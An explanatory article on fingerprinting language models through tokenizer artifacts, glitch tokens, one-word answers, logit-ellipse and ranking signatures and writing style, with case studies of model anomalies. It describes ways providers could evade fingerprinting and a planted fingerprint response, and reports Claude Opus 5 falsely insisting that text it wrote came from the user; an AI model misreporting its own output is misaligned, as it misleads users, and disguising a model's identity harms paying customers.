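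The instruction did not always work. In a later exchange, the model said it was GLM, made by Z.ai, and explained that a false name would mislead people. Its answer was later confirmed, but until then it was weak evidence by itself, because a model can also get another model's name from its training text or from the user's messages.

One network produced two accounts of its identity within days. In one conversation, the prompt set up a character called "ox-alpha", and in another the model used a different name for itself. This required no change to the weights or the tokenizer, so a given string of digits would have had the same token count in both conversations.

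DEJAN also compared 14 samples of Ox Alpha's writing with writing from five known models, but only 7 were closest to GLM-5.3. The analyses of Quasar Alpha and Pony Alpha described above did not depend on what either model called itself.

### Two signals from different parts of the system

Quasar Alpha's mistranslation of a Chinese phrase and Pony Alpha's count of 9 tokens for a string of digits both involve the tokenizer, but only the mistranslation is evidence about the network, because the network has to process the token and produce the wrong words. The serving software can count a prompt's tokens as soon as the tokenizer has finished, without running the network.

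A model's persona cannot change the number of tokens in a given string, but it can change the length of a reply, since a talkative character writes more tokens than a terse one. Testers should therefore use the prompt's token count rather than the reply's.

By the measure of variance introduced at the beginning, these counts would be a perfect signature in some comparisons. For the 15-digit number, GLM-4, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 produce 9, 15 and 5 tokens under every persona, so all of the variance is between models. Adding Llama 3 leaves that share at 100%, even though Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 have the same count. In a comparison of only GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, the counts don't vary, so the share is undefined.

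The count is a property of the service that runs the model, not a behavior of the model, so it isn't a signature in the sense used here. It helps identify a model in the same way as an error code or the format of an identification number.

Glitch responses can distinguish models that share a tokenizer. Ada and curie use the same vocabulary, so their token counts would be identical, but when both were asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", curie gave "Go" a probability over 4,000 times as high as ada did. Glitch responses are less stable than token counts, though. One base model had two candidate answers, and after post-training, different versions of it were each certain of a different one. The matching experiment also never varied the persona, so it can't show how much a prompt might change the responses.

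Providers can interfere with both signals. Adding a fixed number of tokens to every total makes no difference, because the subtraction removes it. Rounding every total up to the next ten could hide the effect of a single word, since 2,014 and 2,018 both become 2,020. A tester could get around this by adding 50 copies of " elephant", which should raise the total by about 200. Rounding would then change the estimate for one copy by less than 0.2 tokens. But if a marketplace counted tokens for all its models with one standard tokenizer, every model would produce the same counts, and repeating the word would not help identify the model's own tokenizer.

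If a provider removes or replaces glitch tokens before they reach the network, the model will seem normal. A characteristic mistake is therefore better evidence for a match than a correct answer is against one.

Neither signal identifies the operator. GLM-5.3-Flash's weights are public, so any company with enough hardware can run the model under a different name without changing its token counts or its mistakes. This matters to paying customers. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) notes that customers of resellers and marketplaces have no technical means of confirming that they are getting the advertised model. Recent audits found that a substantial fraction of commercial services deviated from the developer's original weights.

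Token counts would expose a reseller who replaced a GLM model with one from the Llama family, but not one who sold GLM-5.3-Flash as GLM-5.3 or altered the weights and kept the tokenizer. Bruckner instead identifies models by the distribution of their one-token answers, which comes from the network itself.

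## Anomalies that resemble glitch tokens but have other causes

Odd replies are evidence about a model's tokens only if the tokens caused them. People, including researchers, sometimes call any strange output a glitch token. *GlitchPatch* cites a bug report about endless repetition in GPT-6 and a post about odd text from Claude Opus 5 as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current models. But the post about Claude names no faulty token and offers a different explanation.

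### A message that Claude finished

In late July 2026, users of Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 5 found that short messages that introduced some text but didn't include it could make the model write as if it were the user. Sometimes the model replied that no text had arrived. At other times it wrote the missing text itself, such as a request to rewrite a story about a duck, or a long conversation between a user and an assistant.

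Hruss described this on the forum LessWrong in *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026). Hruss at first thought the model was revealing other people's prompts, but later came to think it was acting like a base model and continuing an incomplete prompt. If the message promised a story or a mathematical proof, the model wrote one, although the proofs were poor. Prompting techniques from before ChatGPT also worked well. When Hruss asked the model why it had written the text, it consistently claimed the text had come from the user.

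Nicholls, a doctoral student in social psychology, takes a similar view in *What Claude saw below* (2026) after generating several hundred of these replies. Nicholls found that they often began in the middle of a sentence and switched between speakers. Many used details from Claude's saved memory of earlier chats. One reply was a rejection letter from a medical journal for a study that Nicholls had never carried out. Such details can't have come from a stranger's conversation, which is one reason Nicholls thinks a leak very unlikely. A leak also isn't needed to explain the replies, because the network is trained on countless user messages during post-training and can write new ones in the same style.

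The behavior depended heavily on the account and the settings. One reader of Hruss's post got it in about 70% of attempts on Claude's website, with reasoning set to low or medium. Another got it almost every time through OpenRouter with reasoning off. A third failed more than thirty times on the website with memory off, then succeeded through Anthropic's API. If the true rate were 70%, thirty failures in a row would be practically impossible (0.3³⁰ is about 2 in 10¹⁶), so luck can't explain the difference. The wording may explain it, since small changes mattered a lot. But one reader who compared accounts on the same payment plan concluded that some could not produce the behavior at all, probably because the service routed their messages differently.

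Memory had no consistent effect. Many users could not reproduce the behavior with memory switched on, but Nicholls could. From 2 August, Nicholls could no longer trigger it reliably in Opus 5, though the previous model, Opus 4.8, still responded. Anthropic may have fixed the newer model, but had not commented publicly when Nicholls wrote.

### Claude's habits in the user's words

If the network had simply gone back to base-model prediction, the supposed user text should have read as if many different people wrote it. Some of it did seem very informal, and one reader found it much more human than Claude's usual prose. But Hruss noticed that the "users" also favored Claude's mannerisms, including em dashes and the word "genuinely". Nicholls found the same habits, along with "load-bearing", even in passages attributed to Nicholls. Those passages didn't sound like Nicholls at all, presumably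 because the saved memory contained summaries instead of Nicholls's own writing.

Hruss suggests that the network has come to treat these mannerisms as features of all text. A reader suggested instead that some of the Assistant's traits leak into the model's imitation of users. If Hruss is right, the mannerisms should also appear when the model continues text unlike a chat, such as a court judgment or an old novel, whereas if the reader is right, they should be strongest in conversations. Anthropic could also compare these replies with those of the base model, which it has not released.

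Other effects of post-training also survived. Nicholls reports that when Claude appeared as a character in the replies, it never gave in to simulated users' harmful requests. Many of the most alarming replies ended with a new speaker presenting the preceding text as a passage from a novel or something found elsewhere. The replies often focused on delusions, self-harm and attempts to get around safety rules, which some readers took as a sign that the model was drawing on safety training. This focus may also have had other causes, since Hruss thought people were more likely to post such replies than recipes, and Nicholls's saved memory was full of research on delusions.

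The model continued the user's text, as a base model would, but with weights that post-training had changed. "Base model" therefore describes the task better than it describes the network. The persona that normally answers was missing from many replies, though some of its style remained.

According to the reports, certain punctuation or formatting at the end of the message triggered the behavior, while similar-looking marks did not. This might suggest a glitch token, since a different mark is usually a different token. But one mark may also be a better sign than another that more text will follow. A reader compared the trigger to a separator between training documents, after which a network learns to expect a new piece of text. If that is the cause, the token produces odd behavior because the network has learned it well, rather than because it is under-trained.

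### An emoji that doesn't exist

There is no seahorse emoji, but in September 2025 users noticed that ChatGPT insisted there was one. It printed other emoji, corrected itself, and tried again. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes GPT-5 alternating between yes and no while printing horses, unicorns and sea animals, and eventually suggesting a combination of two existing emoji.

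Theia Vogel, an independent researcher, published an analysis that year. *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two possible reasons she gives for the false belief. Many people also remember a seahorse emoji, so the claim that one exists may be common in the training text. Or both people and models may assume that one exists because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes so many other sea animals. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji failed in 2018.

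The belief explains why a model answers yes, but not why it then prints a horse. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* credits the following explanation to Brian Huang. To write an emoji, the network must produce a final vector h close to that emoji's output embedding. For a seahorse, it produces a vector that combines "seahorse" and "emoji". No entry in the vocabulary matches this combination, so the output step selects the nearest entry.

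In an invented example, each vector has three numbers, which stand for "horse", "sea" and "emoji", and h is (1, 1, 2).

| Output | Embedding e | Score e · h | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 3 | 42% |
| Fish emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 3 | 42% |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 16% |

A seahorse emoji at (1, 1, 1) would score 4 and take 53% of the probability, but the table has no such row. In real vocabularies an emoji may take several tokens, so the model makes this choice in steps. Once the model has printed a horse emoji, that emoji becomes part of its input, and it has to continue text that announces a seahorse and then shows a horse. A correction and another attempt are both likely continuations.

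*The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) accurately calls the missing seahorse emoji a vocabulary gap, but the gap originates in Unicode, which has no such emoji. No tokenizer could fill it, not even a byte-level one, because no sequence of bytes encodes a seahorse emoji. The network represents something that no vocabulary can express, whereas a glitch token is a vocabulary entry that the network has barely learned.

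Models from several developers make the mistake. Futurism reports it in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Seahorse Benchmark*, an informal test by SeahorseBench, also found it in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The test also recorded one reply in which Mistral Small 3.2 answered yes, printed a unicorn, and corrected itself in the same sentence. According to heise online, Google's Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly but also had information about the online discussion of the emoji. That information may have come from a search or newer training text, so the correct answers don't show that the models' networks never had the problem.

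### A name that ChatGPT could not write

In late 2024, ChatGPT broke off mid-reply and showed an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". This looked even more like a glitch token than the seahorse did, because a specific string caused the failure and rephrasing the request didn't help. Users speculated about who the name belonged to and why he might want it hidden.

The cause was a filter outside the network. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. A few other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over false statements by ChatGPT. Developers using OpenAI's models outside the ChatGPT website could get them to write the names normally.

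A misread token usually leads to a wrong word, as with " SolidGoldMagikarp". Here the reply was normal up to the name and then ended in a software error, which suggested a different cause. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a glitch token can also lead a model to end its reply early.

### Four checks

Four checks help to separate a tokenizer fault from other causes. The table shows how they apply to each case.

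| Check | Claude's unfinished message | Seahorse emoji | "David Mayer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the same text differently | No reported test | No split can spell a missing emoji | Would not affect a filter that reads text |
| Try another model with the same vocabulary | Opus 4.8 is affected, but whether it shares the vocabulary is unclear | GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b both fail, as do models with other vocabularies | The same model writes the name outside ChatGPT |
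| Inspect the embedding | Weights not public | The emoji has no embedding | Weights not public |
| Bypass the product's filters | The behavior remains | The behavior remains | The failure disappears |

The first check is the most direct, provided that the text stays the same. Someone who runs an open model can give it token numbers and change only how the text is split into tokens. Users of a chat service can send only text, so they often put spaces or hyphens between the letters, which can mislead them. A filter that searches for "David Mayer" would probably miss "D-a-v-i-d M-a-y-e-r", so the hyphens would seem to fix the problem, just as they might with a glitch token.

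If a new split doesn't help, the tokenizer may still be responsible, because the new pieces can cause problems of their own. *GlitchPatch* reports that splitting the glitch tokens of three models into single characters or bytes fixed only 48% to 54% of them, while searching for the best split fixed 85% to 89%. Someone who tried only single characters or bytes would have mistaken at least 35% of each model's glitch tokens for some other kind of fault. Results from several different splits are therefore much better evidence.

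The second check needs a control with a different tokenizer, because an artifact of one vocabulary should disappear in models that split the text differently. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b both use the o200k vocabulary, while Claude uses a different tokenizer. Claude handled the Chinese spam phrases correctly, which supports o200k as the cause of those errors, but all three models make the seahorse mistake. When a mistake persists across tokenizers, the cause is probably something else the models share, such as similar training text or, in this case, Unicode.

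Making this comparison for Claude's unfinished messages would require knowing which Claude models share a tokenizer. Token counts, like those that helped identify Pony Alpha, could provide some evidence. If an affected model and an unaffected one had identical counts, the difference between them would probably come from the weights or the service.

A token's embedding can show that the token is under-trained, but a normal embedding doesn't rule out a tokenizer problem, since even well-trained tokens failed in the phrases made of incomplete characters. In the seahorse case, a researcher could inspect the embeddings of the horse and fish emoji that the model prints by mistake, but has little reason to expect a fault there, because the model usually recognizes these emoji well enough to correct itself.

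Bypassing the filters showed that they caused the "David Mayer" errors. A filter can't explain the seahorse emoji mistake, because open models make it too, without any company's chat website. Claude's behavior also appeared through the developer interface, in some cases more easily than on the website, so the website's software can't be the whole cause. Differences between accounts still suggest that the service affects how often the behavior occurs. The developer interface also doesn't give direct access to the network, because Anthropic's software formats each message before the network receives it.

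An outsider could learn more about the Claude case by testing four kinds of message, with or without a promise of more text and with or without the final mark that seemed to trigger the behavior. Each kind would need perhaps a hundred attempts through the API, with the same settings and on the same day in case Anthropic changes something. If the promise triggers the behavior with many different endings, the unfinished message is the likely cause. If the mark triggers it without a promise, the cause is more likely to be the token or its learned role as a separator. Existing reports suggest that the promise alone rarely triggers the behavior, but they cover different wordings, accounts and settings.

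Even if the mark proved decisive, only Anthropic could test whether its token was the cause, by giving the network the same characters split into different tokens. That might be impossible, since the mark may be a basic unit that can't be split any other way. Anthropic would then have to examine the token's embedding and check whether the token causes trouble elsewhere.

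## Signatures that do not depend on the tokenizer

Glitch tokens can reveal which network is running because different networks mishandle them in different ways. Researchers have also identified networks from common words that the networks handle well, and from the numerical scores the networks assign to those words. These methods are the main alternatives to tokenizer artifacts, and some may be more stable across personas or better at telling models apart.

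### One-word answers

Language models are bad at choosing at random. When Bruckner asked each of four models thirty times for a random number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, while GPT-4o spread its answers over several numbers, including 42, 37 and 57.

In July 2026 Bruckner put ten questions of this kind to 165 models in four languages. Other questions asked for a color, a city or the result of a coin flip. Suppose two models give each possible answer with probabilities P and Q, and M is the average of P and Q. The distance between the models on that question is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

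JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

where the sums run over all possible answers. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are the same and 1 if the models never give the same answer. If one model always answers 42, and another answers 42 half the time and 47 the other half, the distance is about 0.31.

When distances were averaged over all questions and languages, the median was 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models. A customer could check a model's identity by accepting any distance below a chosen limit. At the limit where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally common, both rates were 7.3%. With a single question in one language, they rose to 23.3%.

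The distances are less informative about ancestry. A model's nearest neighbor belonged to the same family in 59.5% of cases, compared with 18.4% by chance. One Nvidia model built on Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model, which Bruckner attributes to heavy post-training.

The tokenizer still somewhat influences these answers. Qwen2.5's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so a model that uses it must generate "4" and then "2", while a Llama 3 model can generate 42 in one step. But the answers also depend on the training text and on post-training, so models with the same tokenizer can tend toward different answers.

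Bruckner gave every model the same system prompt, which required one-word answers. *Forty Questions* (2026) varied the prompt. Fourteen models answered 31 questions with no system prompt, as "a helpful assistant", and as a made-up character called Ava, "a friendly assistant". The researchers compared the answers with 94 model profiles, all built without a system prompt. With each question asked four times, they identified the right model 100% of the time with no system prompt, 94% with the helpful assistant and 91% with Ava. In the hardest of the test's four settings, the rates were 66%, 60% and 56%. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

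This tests a persona directly, which the research on glitch tokens does not. But Ava differs from a default assistant in little more than her name. With only fourteen models, each one accounts for 7 percentage points, so one or two models could explain the whole drop from 100% to 91%. A stronger character would probably cause a larger drop. A model playing a pirate may well answer "parrot" when asked for a random animal, and a prompt can give a character a lucky number. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) finds that models' favorite numbers persist even at very high temperatures, but suggests that detailed prompts could partly change the results.

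Changing the company that runs the model matters less. *Forty Questions* identified all ten models on a second host using profiles collected elsewhere, and the scorer recorded the guesses before seeing the correct answers.

### Ranked words from inside the network

A network ranks every entry in its vocabulary before the system picks one, and the runners-up are informative too. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave models 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of Bhutan is". For each sentence, they took the network's internal vector near the end of its layers and multiplied it by the output embeddings, as if it were the final vector h. They kept the 20 highest-scoring tokens, converted them to text, and compared the lists from two models:

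similarity = words on both lists / words on either list

Two 20-word lists that share 10 words contain 30 different words, so their similarity is 10/30, or 0.33. The table shows averages over all the sentences.

| Pair of models | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B before and after post-training | 0.81 |
| Different sizes of Pythia, trained on identical data | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek's R1 distillations and their base models | 0.39 |
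| No documented relationship | 0.22 |

DeepSeek made the distillations by training other developers' models on text from R1, so each distillation descends from its base model. The Pythia models in the second row share no weights, yet they scored as more alike than the distillations and their base models did. A high score therefore doesn't prove that one model descends from another. When Wu and colleagues searched 33 candidates for the base models of five distillations, the correct model ranked first for one distillation and second for the other four.

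Two models with the same vocabulary produce more matching words whatever the sentence, so Wu and colleagues also compared lists from different sentences and subtracted that similarity. Shared training data still had an effect, even between models with different tokenizers. Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, which were trained on the same collection of text, had a corrected similarity of 0.35 based on their final output scores, compared with 0.15 for a set of unrelated pairs.

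Before comparing lists, Wu and colleagues discard what they call glitch tokens, which are tokens whose output embedding is more than five times the median length or less than a fifth of it. A token with a very long embedding e can get an extreme score e · h for many different vectors h, so it could appear on many lists regardless of the sentence.

The method works without these tokens, so a network's ordinary words are enough to identify related networks. Glitch tokens may still be useful for this, since the main results include no comparison with the discarded tokens left in. The filter also only removes words from the output lists, whereas the experiment with " SolidGoldMagikarp" put a glitch token in the prompt and used the network's response to it. The filter misses under-trained tokens of normal length, which Land and Bartolo's indicator can detect by their direction.

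Wu and colleagues used sentences without a chat format or a system prompt, so they did not test personas. Such bare text may not bring out the Assistant at all, as when Claude continued a request for a poem as if it were part of a programmer's notebook. The score of 0.81 therefore may not be evidence that adding the Assistant changes the rankings very little.

### Scores that lie on an ellipse

The most stable candidate comes from the last step of the network's calculation. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, use the fact that nearly all current models rescale their final vector to a fixed length before they calculate the output scores. Call the rescaled vector x, and simplify by setting its length to 1. The network then stretches x by a learned vector γ, adds another learned vector β, and multiplies the result by the table of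 output embeddings W:

s = W(γ ⊙ x + β)

Here s contains one score for each vocabulary entry, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. All vectors of length 1 lie on a sphere. The weights stretch, rotate and shift this sphere the same way every time, producing an ellipse with as many dimensions as x, often several thousand. Every set of scores the network can produce lies on that ellipse.

In a small invented example, x has two numbers, a and b, so a² + b² = 1. The vocabulary has three tokens, γ changes nothing, β is zero, and W produces the scores

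s₁ = 2a, s₂ = b, s₃ = a + b

Whatever the prompt, the scores satisfy two equations:

s₃ = s₁/2 + s₂ and (s₁/2)² + s₂² = 1

Suppose the default assistant persona produces x = (0.6, 0.8) and a pirate persona produces x = (0.8, −0.6). The scores are (1.2, 0.8, 1.4) for the assistant and (1.6, −0.6, 0.2) for the pirate. The most probable token changes from the third to the first, but both sets of scores satisfy both equations. The scores (1, 1, 1.5) satisfy only the first equation, so this network can't have produced them.

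A persona prompt can move x around the sphere, but it can't change W, γ or β. This follows from the network's design, so it applies to every persona, including untested ones. In real models, a small constant in the rescaling step puts the scores slightly inside the ellipse, and rounding adds small errors.

Finlayson and colleagues tested whether the ellipses distinguish Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss. They first adjusted each model's outputs to satisfy the other models' linear equations (their versions of the first equation above), so that only the ellipse could separate them. Each output was closest to its own model's ellipse by several orders of magnitude. The method even distinguished Olmo 2 from the version its developers saved just before it.

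The ellipse is also hard to fake. An attacker needs about d(d + 3)/2 complete sets of scores to work it out from the outputs of a network whose x has d numbers, or 8.4 million sets when d is 4,096. The researchers estimate that the data alone would cost over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. Fitting the ellipse would then take thousands of years, by a rough extrapolation.

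Checking this signature requires far more access than reading a model's written replies. The tester needs log-probabilities for at least d tokens, plus either the final layer's weights or the ellipse itself. The log-probabilities are the scores minus a constant that is the same for every token, which the tester can remove by subtracting the average. In 2025 OpenAI was the only major provider that offered log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models and with workarounds.

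A related signature needs only the order in which a model ranks its tokens. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible rankings. In one example with seven tokens and a three-number vector, 352 of the 5,040 rankings were possible. The signature is very sensitive to changes in the weights. After one training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.00012, a small Pythia model could no longer produce any of 100 full rankings from the earlier version. But the rankings have to be long. In a single trial, it took the top 2,481 tokens to distinguish Olmo 3 8B from its post-trained version.

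### Models trained on identical data

A classifier can sometimes tell networks apart by their text even when they share both a tokenizer and training data. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three models with 1 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the training text. A classifier correctly identified which model had written a given passage 46.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With three models of different sizes, it was right 55.6% of the time.

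A classifier that is right 46.1% of the time on single passages can still identify a model if it sees enough of that model's passages. Its most common answer over 100 passages would be right about 98% of the time, assuming that it is equally accurate for all three models, that its errors are split evenly between the two wrong answers, and that the passages are independent.

When only the starting weights differed, accuracy was 39.9%. In longer runs of up to 1 trillion tokens, models that differed only in their starting weights or only in the order of the text became harder to tell apart as training continued. Starting weights therefore leave traces in ordinary writing, but these fade with training. The earlier guess was that starting weights also cause networks' odd responses to glitch tokens. Glitch tokens might preserve the traces for longer in models with a separate input table, such as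 GPT-J, but Suzuki and colleagues did not test glitch tokens.

Their models were base models without system prompts. The traces remained after a short round of instruction training, with the classifier still getting about 40% of passages right. The effect of a persona is unknown.

### Writing style

Commercial models differ in many more ways, so they are easier to recognize from their writing. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It identified the source of 97.1% of new replies, compared with 20% for guessing. For four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy was only 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

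To find out what the classifier was using, the researchers altered the replies and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| Change to the replies | Correct, five chat models |
|---|---|
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| The same, with words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same, with letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
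| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Much of the evidence is in the choice of words, but paraphrases and translations that replace most of the words still leave enough evidence to identify the model. The remaining clues probably include what a reply covers and in how much detail. Each row of the table has its own classifier, so the table shows how much identifying information remains in the text. A classifier trained only on the original replies might do much worse on paraphrases.

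Format instructions had little effect. Among four open models, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% with instructions to write one short paragraph, and to 91.4% with instructions to use plain text. A persona could have a much larger effect, since in the study described earlier it accounted for about half of the variation in Qwen3-4B's writing style.

Style also depends heavily on post-training. When Sun and colleagues trained base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they trained two copies of one Qwen base model, one on Llama's replies and the other on Gemma's, the classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. Much of what it recognizes is therefore a style that the network learned from examples and that further training can replace.

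In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) distinguished even between adaptations of one base model that differed only in a small set of added weights. The signal weakened when they changed the wording, but a substantial part remained.

### How the rivals compare with tokenizer artifacts

| Signature | Effect of a persona | What it can distinguish | Access needed | Ways to remove it |
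|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token counts | None, by reasoning | Tokenizers | Token totals for prompts | Use one standard tokenizer for all counts |
| Responses to glitch tokens | Not tested | Some networks with the same tokenizer | Replies or, better, probabilities | Replace the tokens in the input |
| One-word answers | Small for a mild persona, by experiment | Most of 94 models | About a hundred short replies | Specify the answers in a prompt |
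| Ranked words | Not tested | Related and unrelated models | Weights, or the top few output tokens | Unclear |
| Ellipse | None, by reasoning | Individual sets of weights | Log-probabilities and the final layer | Change the weights or the scores |
| Writing style | Not tested | Chat models from different developers | Longer replies | Summarize the replies or retrain the model |

The ellipse is at least as stable across personas as any tokenizer artifact. Token counts are guaranteed to be just as stable, but they describe the tokenizer, not the network. The argument that glitch tokens are stable is weaker. A persona can easily change a model's favorite animal but probably can't make the model repeat an under-trained token, so that failure may be more stable than a one-word answer.

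The percentages from the experiments on telling models apart aren't directly comparable. Sun and colleagues' classifier had five models to choose from, while *Forty Questions* had 94, so the 91% in *Forty Questions* is arguably more impressive. Glitch tokens haven't been tested on that scale. The models that Suzuki and colleagues trained with different seeds would make a good test because they share a tokenizer but have different weights, so their ellipses should differ.

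One-word answers are the most practical choice for a tester who can only read replies. The questions look ordinary, and the tester doesn't need to know the vocabulary, whereas a tester who uses glitch tokens must first find suitable ones.

How easily a provider can remove a signature depends on what it is willing to change. Any change to the final layer alters the ellipse, so a little further training removes the original signature. The response that Cai and colleagues planted survived such training, but a provider could filter out glitch tokens with little effect on ordinary users. Common words are harder to filter. Bruckner argues that a provider can't recognize every rewording of a request for a random number, but did not test whether the answers stay the same when the wording changes. A provider can disguise a model's style by having a second model rewrite every reply, an approach that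 *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) explores. This adds the cost of running another model, and Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a light paraphrase would leave many clues.
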